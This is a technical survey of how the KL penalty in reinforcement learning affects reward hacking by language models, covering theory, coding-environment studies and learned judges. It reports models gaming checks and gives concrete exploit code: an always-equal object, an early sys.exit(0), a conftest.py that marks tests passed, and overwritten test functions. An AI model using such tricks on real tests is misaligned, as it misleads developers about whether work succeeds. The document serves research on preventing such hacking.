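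A more flexible version of the model, which could represent the ideal mixture, also collapsed when β was small, so limited memory was not the only cause. Early in training, the reward concentrated this version on a few sequences before it could get near the ideal. Starting from a solution trained with a stronger penalty reduced the problem. At the coefficients that most reasoning recipes use, training with a penalty may therefore produce a model closer to one trained without a penalty than to the theoretical optimum.

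### Why the penalty barely resists the first steps

The same mathematics suggests that the penalty is a poor way to delay the onset of an exploit. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference model, and the slope of a smooth function is zero at its minimum. The penalty therefore has no effect on the policy when training begins, but the reward reinforces an exploit as soon as a response uses it successfully.

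How quickly the resistance builds up is easiest to see on a problem where only the exploit can pass. Let $p$ be its probability and $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. The slope of the penalised objective with respect to $L$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,1 - \beta\,(L - L_{ref})\,\big]$$

The 1 in the brackets is the push from the reward, and the other term is the fraction of that push that the penalty cancels. Rad and colleagues likewise find that the penalty's pull is zero at the reference model and grows with the gap in log-odds. For the exploit that starts at 0.09%, the fractions are:

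| Exploit's current probability | Push cancelled at β = 0.02 | Push cancelled at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 23% | 1.2% |

As the exploit grows from 0.09% to 1%, the penalty cancels less than 5% of the push toward it, even at the larger coefficient, so it would lengthen that stage of training by about 5% at most.

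GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a lone success in a group of 16, the division raises the advantage about fourfold, from 0.94 to 3.9, while the penalty stays the same. A β of 0.02 therefore has roughly the effect against a lone exploit that 0.005 would have without the division. The standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is never above 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward's weight in any group with mixed results. The worked example thus overstates how much the penalty would restrain an exploit under standard GRPO.

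Dr. GRPO leaves out this division. That change would make any given β more effective, but Dr. GRPO also leaves out the penalty. Clipping doesn't replace the penalty, since Rad and colleagues show that it has almost no effect on the policy's path when training steps are small.

Resetting the reference model, as *DeepSeek-R1* did, also resets this resistance to zero, even if the exploit has already become common.

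The theory therefore predicts that a small penalty hardly changes when an exploit starts to spread rapidly. Experiments can test this by measuring onset with and without the penalty. The penalty has more influence later, on how widespread the exploit becomes. In Rad and colleagues' model, any β above zero keeps the policy from giving only wrong answers, even when the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. In that case the policy still ends up worse than the reference model, and a smaller β brings it closer to giving only wrong answers.

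Their experiments set β to zero, so they show only what happens without a KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipped some of the checker's verdicts. When the checker accepted 50% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones, accuracy fell from about 13% to 0.16%. When it accepted all correct programs and 70% of wrong ones, accuracy still rose slightly, to 14.6%. Random errors like these are easier to survive than an exploit, because they don't let any particular wrong answer pass every time, as an exploit does.

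### A limit on distance, not direction

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study what the penalty can guarantee about exploits. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and they call an accepted wrong answer a hack. They also assume that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time, without sampling noise.

Under these conditions, training never lowers the penalised objective. Let $p$ be the probability that a response passes and $K$ the average divergence from the reference model. If training starts at the reference model, $K$ starts at zero, so at any later time $t$

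$$p(t) - \beta K(t) \ \ge\ p(0) \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad K(t)\ \le\ \frac{1 - p(0)}{\beta}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The last step uses the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1, and the same bound holds for any reward between 0 and 1. Training without a penalty has no such bound, but this one is very loose. It allows a KL divergence of up to 50 nats at β = 0.02 and up to 1,000 at β = 0.001, while always using the one-in-a-billion exploit takes only 20.7.

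Moya and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that the probability of a hack can differ from its value under the reference model by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the divergence. This limit is informative only when $K$ is below 2, because a probability can't change by more than 1. For a model that rarely passes at the start, the bound on $K$ guarantees a value below 2 only if β is above about 0.5. At ReviewGuard's β of 0.1, the limit on the change is about 2.2, so it is uninformative.

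These bounds apply to how far the policy moves, not to whether it moves towards correct answers or hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no method limited to the checker's feedback can guarantee the right direction. Their proof compares two versions of a task, in which the accepted responses that are correct in one version are hacks in the other, and vice versa. The checker gives the same verdicts in both versions, so the entire training record is the same, including every sample, reward and gradient. Any penalty or controller that relies only on this record therefore makes the same update in both. An update that makes hacks rarer in one version makes correct answers rarer in the other.

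This rules out a guarantee for every possible task, but a penalty may still work on a particular one. Besides the checker's verdicts, training with a KL penalty uses the habits of the starting model, which serves as the reference. If the starting model rarely cheats, staying close to it will usually keep cheating rare. But the training record can't confirm that the starting model rarely cheats. The penalty also holds training back where it would have improved on the starting model's habits.

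Moya and colleagues also explain how hacking can reinforce itself. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so as that share grows, the gradient pushes more strongly towards hacking. The updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones can add to this effect or oppose it, depending on whether they also favour hacks.

### Adding information with audits

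If the checker's feedback isn't enough, training needs another source of information. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses to find out whether they are correct. Their method, projected audit correction, finds the change in the model's parameters that would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate. Because the pass rate stays the same, any probability taken from hacks goes to correct answers.

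The guarantee requires that the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and that the correction be strong enough to outweigh the reward's incentive to hack. Partial audits can also work if the hacks they find point to a change that reduces the others too.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could hack the reward by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of responses to test prompts passed but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

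The hack was easy to find in this test because, before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were hacks. Even partial audits found plenty. A rare exploit is harder to catch. If it makes up 0.7% of accepted responses, a random audit of 100 of them has only about an even chance of including at least one.

### When the reward has no upper limit

A pass/fail reward limits how much an exploit can gain, but some rewards are unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail more severely with unbounded rewards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

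Their main theorem applies when the reference model's rewards have a finite average and a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. In that case, for any target average reward, however high, and any divergence limit above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and very rarely produces a response with an enormous reward. Suppose, for example, that the reference model's chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ adds at least 10 to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.0003 nats, so even a large β would hardly reduce the gain.

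If the enormous scores come from errors in the reward rather than better responses, the policy does no better at the intended task than the reference model. The theorem proves that these policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing.

They also prove a more favourable result, in which a weaker penalty is better. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, that the true reward and the error both have light tails, that the true reward has no upper limit, and that the proxy's distribution is continuous. Then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. Independence is the doubtful condition, since the responses that a reward model overrates may also be worse than average.

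The researchers examined two open reward models to see which case applied in practice. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The high-scoring sequences they found were also so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

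Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Pass/fail checkers are therefore safe from this failure, but not from the ordinary exploits in the worked example, which need only a reward of 1. Capping a naturally unbounded reward also has a drawback. For example, a stock-trading agent's returns are heavy-tailed, and if its developers capped the reward, the agent would have no incentive to take account of very large gains and losses.

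## Do exploits appear sooner without the penalty? Tests in coding environments

If the theory is right, a small penalty should barely delay an exploit. In the most direct test, published in March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained models in one hackable environment at several values of β, including zero. The models learned the exploits faster at lower β, but most of them learned to hack at most values, with or without the penalty.

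### Three exploits and a request not to use them

The study set out to reproduce, with open models and tools, a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to cheat in their training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The researchers examined the effect of β as a side question because the penalty seemed to change the models' visible reasoning in some runs.

They used problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and kept only hard ones, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5%. Honest solutions were therefore a rare way to earn the reward, and the researchers left three easier ways open. One relies on an object that counts as equal to anything:

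```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

A test usually checks whether the program's answer equals the expected one, so a program that returns this object passes. Another exploit calls `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program before the tests run and signals success. The third adds a `conftest.py` file, which the testing tool loads automatically, to change the recorded result to "passed".

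In the main runs, the system prompt described these exploits in detailed English and asked the model not to use them. The model didn't have to find an exploit by chance, so the time before exploits appear mostly measures how long the reward takes to overcome that instruction.

The description may also have made the penalty less effective here than it would be in an environment where the prompt doesn't mention the exploit. The reference model's probabilities depend on the same prompt, so if the description makes an exploit more likely from the start, using that exploit adds less divergence.

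The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The Olmo models had gone through instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI had already fully post-trained the GPT-OSS models. They used DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty, so they added one for the runs with β at 0.005 and 0.02. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as using the required response format.

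### Sooner, but by an unknown amount

All four models learned to hack at at least two of the three β values. For Olmo-32B, Golechha and colleagues ran a wider sweep, combining β values of 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1 with several styles of hint, from subtle suggestions to full code. They conclude that a lower β helped the model learn to hack faster. Low β and detailed English hints also led to hacking most consistently, so the penalty may have stopped some runs from hacking at all before training ended.

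Two Olmo-7B runs that differed only in β (0 and 0.02) had similar hack rates. This fits with the faster learning at low β, since a run that starts hacking later can still catch up.

The finding about speed is based on plotted curves. The researchers don't define onset or list the steps at which it occurred, so "faster" could mean a few steps or a large part of the run.

The simplified exploit from the theory starts at 0.09%, on a problem that nothing else can solve. If training follows the exact gradient, the exploit takes about 2% longer to reach 10% at β = 0.02 than at β = 0, and about 12% longer at β = 0.1. These are rough estimates of what to expect, but a much larger gap in the real runs would mean that the penalty does something this calculation leaves out, such as slowing learning in general.

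Some runs don't have a clear onset. One Olmo-32B run learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero after the model had learned to hack, and with further training the model learned to hack again, more robustly. The researchers have no explanation for this. In such a run, the first rise in hacking and the sustained rise can be far apart, so comparing β values could give different results depending on which one counts as onset. The researchers also could not get GPT-OSS-120B to hack reliably.

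### Removing the penalty was not enough

In another set of runs, the researchers left the exploits out of the prompt and instead fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, such as invented news articles and blog posts. After brief instruction tuning, they applied reinforcement learning with β fixed at zero, a choice they based on the prompted runs. Because they tested no other value, these runs can't show whether a penalty would have delayed the exploits.

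They do show that removing the penalty doesn't guarantee hacking. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. Because of a configuration mistake, the researchers also ran this pipeline with the prompt that described the exploits, and that description led the GPT-OSS models to hack too.

Even the Olmo models needed more exploration to find the exploits, so Golechha and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit and sampled more responses per prompt than in the prompted runs. Sampling more responses gives the policy more chances to produce a rare exploit, and β makes little difference until it does.

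The wording of the system prompt also changed how soon hacking appeared. With β held at 0.02, the researchers trained Olmo-7B with six different endings to the system prompt. The model learned to hack with all six, and soonest when the ending was a request to hack.

### Hacking without a hint at β = 0.001

In the coding environment where Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite `run_tests()`, the prompts do not describe the exploit, which removes that complication. *Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 post that introduced the environment, reports that hacks became more common than correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps in all three runs.

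The post gives the learning rate, group size and batch size, but not β. In their later, larger set of experiments, reported in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a KL penalty throughout, with β = 0.001. They did ten runs per setting instead of three, and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Without a monitor to detect and discourage hacking, the model hacked in all ten runs on the standard problems. The other main settings match those in the post, so the original runs may have used the same β.

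A β of 0.001 restrains this exploit very little. Even if the model always used it, the penalty would subtract only 0.007 from a reward of 1. The environment gives 3 points for passing the tests, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the difference in scale. In the simplified calculation, the exploit would take about 0.1% longer to rise to 10% with this β, or a tenth of a step if the rise takes 100 steps.

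These runs therefore show that a penalty of this size doesn't prevent exploits from appearing. The researchers didn't train a matching set with β = 0, so the runs don't establish that removing the penalty is harmless. The result is still a warning about recipes that keep a penalty of this size or smaller, such as those in *DeepSeek-R1* and *Scaling Up RL*.

Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked once hacks outnumber correct responses in training, or once accuracy falls below half its starting level. This rule is practical for a single value of β, but it could mislead in a comparison between values. If a strong penalty slowed the learning of correct solutions, hacks could outnumber correct responses sooner, even at the same hack rate. Comparing when hacking begins requires a threshold on the hack rate itself.

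### The same pattern in other environments

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also used a β of 0.001 and saw hacking take over much earlier. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and let the models rewrite the test function, but didn't prompt them to. The pattern was the same across five runs of each model.

From the first step, many responses tried to rewrite the tests, but most attempts failed because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own solution couldn't pass. After about ten steps, the models tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of test responses and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%.

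When hacking began here depends on what counts as a hack. Attempts were common from the start, but failed attempts earn no reward for passing the tests, and successful hacks began around step 25. The early attempts also help explain why the penalty offered little protection. The reference model itself often rewrote the tests, so staying close to it didn't prevent the trained model from doing the same.

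The learning rate and the number of responses per step were the same as in *Steering RL Training*, where hacks took 80 to 100 steps to dominate. The models and the details of the environment differed, and these differences may have changed the timing by a factor of three or more. Comparing when hacking began in separate studies therefore can't show the effect of β.

Another sweep that includes β = 0 reports final hack rates but not when hacking began. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used the Countdown-Code puzzles, in which the model can edit the file that tests its answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked examples, 10% of which contained a hack, and then applied reinforcement learning with β at 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The hack rate ended above 96% at all three values.

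The theory predicts this. If the fine-tuned model hacks about 10% of the time, a policy that always hacks has a divergence of only 2.3 nats, so the penalty subtracts 0.023 from its reward at the highest β in the sweep. Damani and colleagues instead argue that the penalty constrains single tokens, while hacking is a property of the whole response, so a hacked response can reuse many of the reference model's tokens and stay close to it. But the expected token-level divergences sum over a response to the divergence between whole responses. The small penalty on a hack that was already common seems enough to explain the result.

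Changing the reward worked much better. Damani and colleagues propose training a second model to tell the policy's responses from the worked examples. The reward for passing the tests is then multiplied by the second model's estimate of the probability that a response is one of the examples. With β at 0.001, hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell to a final rate of 1%. The method needs examples that mostly show honest work, but it distinguishes hacks from solutions, which the KL penalty does not do when both are equally likely under the reference model.

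*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies a very different reward, based on the model's confidence in its own answers. Confidence can grow without any gain in correctness, and accuracy eventually falls. Compared with β = 0, a KL penalty with β = 0.005 did slow the growth in confidence and the loss of variety in responses. It moderately reduced the collapse but didn't fully prevent it.

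A much stronger penalty can cause problems of its own. In a small experiment by Li and colleagues, training without a penalty was already making exploits rarer. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

| Study | Models | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues, prompted runs | Two Olmo, two GPT-OSS | 0, 0.005, 0.02; up to 0.1 for Olmo-32B | Most models hacked at most values; faster at lower β |
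| Golechha and colleagues, synthetic documents | The same four | 0 | Both Olmo models hacked; neither GPT-OSS model did |
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | Not stated | Hacks outnumbered correct answers by steps 80–100 |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.001 | All ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems hacked |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.001 | Successful hacking took over from about step 25 |
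| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 0, 0.001, 0.01 | Final hack rate above 96% at every value |

Only the prompted runs of Golechha and colleagues compare how quickly models learn to exploit a test suite with and without the penalty. The studies that used a single β show what can happen at that value, and the Countdown-Code sweep shows the outcome at the end of training.

### Faster hacking or faster learning?

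The penalty discourages every change in the policy, including changes that developers want, so a run without it may reach the exploit sooner simply because it learns everything faster.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on CodeContests with the same three kinds of exploit available but not described in the prompt. The share of solutions that passed a full set of tests rose to 49% near step 100, then fell to 12% as hacking became dominant. They define the onset of hacking as the first time the hack rate reaches 25% in two consecutive evaluations, which happened at about step 164.

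Their description of the training setup doesn't give β, but suppose a stronger penalty made every stage of the run take 20% more steps. A plot against training steps would show hacking begin 33 steps later, at about step 197, even though the model had made the same amount of honest progress by then as before.

Whether such a delay helps depends on when training stops. A developer who always trains for 180 steps would stop before exploits appear in the slower run but after they appear in the faster one. A developer who instead trains until the model reaches a target score would train the slower model for longer and gain no protection.

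To separate the two effects, researchers could compare runs at equal reward instead of at equal steps. The proxy reward is a poor choice for this because hacks raise it. The true reward is better, at least until hacking begins to lower it.

Researchers could also compare runs at equal divergence from the reference model. Golechha and colleagues recorded the divergence during training, so in principle they could plot hack rates against it. But hacking itself increases the divergence. An exploit whose rate grows from 0.09% to 50% adds about 2.8 nats, so two runs with the same total divergence may have changed in different ways.

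The cleanest control would be to repeat the runs at each β with the loopholes closed. If the penalty slowed learning in those runs as much as it delayed hacking in the original runs, the delay would not be specific to exploits. For the prompted experiments, Golechha and colleagues trained such a baseline only at β = 0.02.

The theory gives some reason to expect the penalty to slow rare behaviours more than common ones, because it grows with the change in a behaviour's odds. For example, if correct answers rise from 20% to 50% on one problem and an exploit rises from 0.09% to 50% on another, then at β = 0.02 the penalty cancels about 3% of the push towards correct answers and 14% of the push towards the exploit by the time each reaches 50%.

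This advantage disappears if correct answers are as rare as the exploit. This was likely the case in the UK study, where even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only one in 20 problems, so the penalty may have held back honest solutions as much as hacks.

### Other settings that change onset

All the runs in the UK study used DAPO, which raises GRPO's upper clipping limit and skips groups in which every response earns the same score. These choices were the same at every β, so they don't explain the difference within the study, but they limit how far the result applies to ordinary GRPO.

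Skipping groups may have weakened the penalty. When all the responses in a group hack successfully, their advantages are zero, so in ordinary GRPO only the KL penalty contributes to the gradient, pulling the policy back towards the reference model. Skipping the group removes that pull. The same happens when every response fails. A sweep with ordinary GRPO might therefore find a larger effect of β, especially on the hack rate late in training.

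In the experiments on confidence rewards, training three times on each batch instead of once also made the decline come sooner, though the final accuracy was the same. Anyone who changed the number of updates per batch along with β could easily attribute the earlier decline to the missing penalty.

Problem difficulty has a large measured effect on hacking. Wong and colleagues compared their standard training set, on which the starting model scored 20%, with an easier one on which it scored 49%. Without monitoring, the model hacked in every run on the standard set but in only 60% of runs on the easier set. Across their experiments, hacking began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. Training on the easier set for 800 steps instead of 400 barely changed the final hack rate, so easier problems seem to have prevented some of the hacking, not just delayed it.

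Wu and Tang found a similar effect and tested its cause. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and did return to it. They then limited the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. With lower limits, both models began to hack successfully sooner. Since the problems stayed the same, this is good evidence that models start hacking sooner when they earn too little reward from honest solutions.

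It also suggests that a penalty could backfire by slowing honest learning. Correct answers would then stay scarce for longer, and the exploit would face less competition from them. No published sweep has tested this, but the possibility is another reason to record honest performance as well as the hack rate at each β.

Finally, there are few runs. The prompted sweep appears to have one run for each combination of model and β, although the different hint styles give Olmo-32B some partial repeats. On the easier problems of Wong and colleagues, where 60% of runs hacked, two runs with identical settings would have a 48% chance of differing in whether hacking appears at all. If only one of them had used a penalty, the difference would look like an effect of the penalty. On the standard problems every run hacked, so repeats there would mainly measure how much the timing varies.

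If β had no effect, four runs would have a one-in-24 chance of starting to hack in order of β. The same order across all three hint styles would be very unlikely by chance. So even with one run per combination of β and hint style, the step at which each Olmo-32B run began to hack would help show whether β affects when hacking starts.

A larger test would not require much compute by the standards of this research. A run in the Qwen3-4B environment takes about 8 to 12 hours on one H200 processor, so ten runs with β = 0 and ten with β = 0.02 would take roughly 160 to 240 processor-hours. The test could also cover other model families, since *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a similar CodeContests setup, with both prompted and document-trained versions, for models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

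## Rewards from judges, reward models and format checks

The coding environments had only a few loopholes, and exploiting each one required a particular trick, such as replacing the test function. Many other tasks have no test suite or single right answer, so developers score responses with a learned model, which may be a reward model trained on preferences or a language-model judge that reads a response and writes a score.

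A checker that compares final numbers accepts a faulty solution only when it ends in the right number. A learned scorer can misjudge many kinds of response, so the policy has many more ways to earn undeserved reward. The strongest evidence for the KL penalty still comes from training with learned scorers.

### True reward at a given distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against a reward model for too long. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models.

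The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Without a KL penalty, the true reward roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so a policy could move further from its starting point before the true reward began to fall.

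Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar text. For example, a reward model that learned to give longer answers higher scores may still do so when answers are far longer than is useful.

They then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty did not change the true reward at any given divergence from the starting model. It made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would. It also widened the gap between proxy and true reward, so the researchers left it out of all their other experiments. They warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

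If the result holds generally, a developer who knows when to stop training loses nothing by dropping the KL penalty. But both knowing when to stop and choosing a good β require some measure of the true reward.

### How often learned scorers are wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' error rates before any reinforcement learning. The judges scored responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. Each judge's decisions were then compared with the majority vote of three frontier models. The table gives the share of all decisions in which the judge credited a criterion that the majority rejected.

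| Judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

In the LeetCode environment, by comparison, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses before training. The earlier figure counts criteria and this one counts whole responses, so they are not directly comparable, but the judges' favourable errors are clearly not rare.

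So a KL penalty can keep the policy away from strange text, but it does little about mistakes that the judge already makes on ordinary responses. The policy can exploit those mistakes without moving far from the reference model, as with the puzzle models that fine-tuning had already taught to hack.

The training runs, which all used GRPO with β at 0.01, fit this explanation. At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

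The judge made ordinary mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements or crediting a claim that the answer only implied. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, so the policy was mostly producing more of the kinds of answers the judge had misjudged from the start. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter one.

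A KL penalty of 0.01 therefore didn't stop the model from hacking the weaker judge, but a better judge greatly reduced the hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They always used the penalty, so they can't say how much worse hacking would have been at β = 0.

### The same task with an exact checker and a judge

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) varied both the type of reward and the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, a rule compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was given the problem, the correct answer and the model's reasoning, and scored the solution's correctness from 1 to 5.

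For each type of reward, the researchers compared training without regularisation, with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, and with gradient regularisation, their proposed replacement for the penalty. The table shows accuracy on test problems, which measures the true reward in both cases. Figures after ± are standard deviations across three runs.

| Reward and model | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
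|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 56.2 ± 1.0% |
| Exact checker, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the exact checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to far below its level before training when there was no penalty. The penalty prevented the collapse, but the model still finished 17 points below the one trained with the exact checker and the same penalty.

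The policies without regularisation exploited the judge through formatting. In the 0.5B runs, the judge's scores rose steeply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the responses filled with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The starting model would rarely write such text, so this is the kind of exploit a KL penalty is best suited to discourage.

The evidence for the penalty is weaker than it appears in the table. For the 0.5B model with a judge, the penalty's advantage was only 3.5 points, which could be chance given the variation between runs. Most of the evidence comes from the 1.5B model, for which Ackermann and colleagues don't report the variation between runs. The gap there is more than 50 points, far larger than the variation in the other cells, but one run may collapse early and another late or not at all.

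The researchers also didn't tune β for these runs. They took the value from their experiments with reward models, and it is 50 times the one in *DeepSeek-R1*. A smaller β might have reduced the 0.5B model's accuracy less with the exact checker, but it might also have done less to stop the 1.5B model from exploiting the judge. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularisation either, but they did try two learning rates, both with gradient regularisation and without any regularisation, and chose the higher one for gradient regularisation.

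The judge was also weak, since it was no larger than the bigger policy. The 0.5B model did about as well when trained with a 4B judge and no regularisation as it did with the original judge and gradient regularisation.

### Points for formatting

Even with an exact checker, these experiments also rewarded formatting. A correct answer earned up to 2 points. A response could earn another 3 for its format: 1 for following the layout exactly, 1 for following it apart from spacing, and half a point each for matching tags and for giving an integer. A wrong answer in the right format could therefore earn more than the 2 points available for correctness.

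Without regularisation, the 0.5B model concentrated on the formatting points, and its accuracy suffered. With gradient regularisation, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. Ackermann and colleagues call the excessive focus on formatting a kind of reward hacking, though they accept that neither reward was hackable on its own. It is a mild kind, because both checks worked as intended and the problem was their relative weight. Giving correctness more weight would be an obvious remedy. The KL penalty did not help, since accuracy was lower with it than without it.

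They make a similar argument about MATH, a harder set of problems, where the 1.5B model reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unregularised model's accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels and rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest. The researchers interpret this as the model hacking the reward by focusing on easy questions. But accuracy also fell in the second-easiest group, from 76.2% to 73.9%, and the checker wasn't rewarding wrong answers, so a general decline late in training seems as good an explanation. They didn't test a KL penalty on MATH.

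### Reward models and early stopping

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reward models, using AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for training the reward models and later compared the policies' responses with reference answers. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's response.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
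| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here the penalty helped at every size, by 4 to 9 points. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty works like early stopping, which is hard to reconcile with this result because all these runs used early stopping, including those without a penalty. The older result may not carry over to GRPO and newer models. Tuning may also explain some of the gap, since the researchers picked the best of up to five values of β for each model, while the runs without regularisation had no β to tune.

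They repeated the procedure twice more for the 1.5B model, with new starting policies and reward models. The KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the three runs, a much wider spread than the differences between methods. Gradient regularisation did best in two runs, and reference resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

When the task was summarising Reddit posts, reference resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B, a small open model, from 62.2% to 78.1%, but they didn't help Qwen2.5-1.5B. In theory, the best policy after $k$ rounds with resets is the same as the best policy in a single round with β divided by $k$, but in training, a weaker fixed penalty gave Pythia a similar proxy reward and a clearly lower true reward than resets did. The researchers conclude that the path training takes matters as well as the best policy under the penalty, and they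 looked for a way to influence that path directly.

### How gradient regularisation works

The idea behind gradient regularisation is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy makes the score drop. Genuinely good behaviour should be less fragile. The method steers training towards flatter regions and doesn't use a reference model at all. One training step goes as follows:

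1. Sample responses, score them, and compute the gradient of the training loss, $g_1$.
2. Move the parameters a tiny distance $\varepsilon g_1$, in the direction that makes the loss worse. The embedding and output layers stay as they are.
3. Compute the gradient again at this shifted point, using the same responses, to get $g_2$.
4. Restore the original parameters and update them with the combined gradient

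$$g = g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}$$

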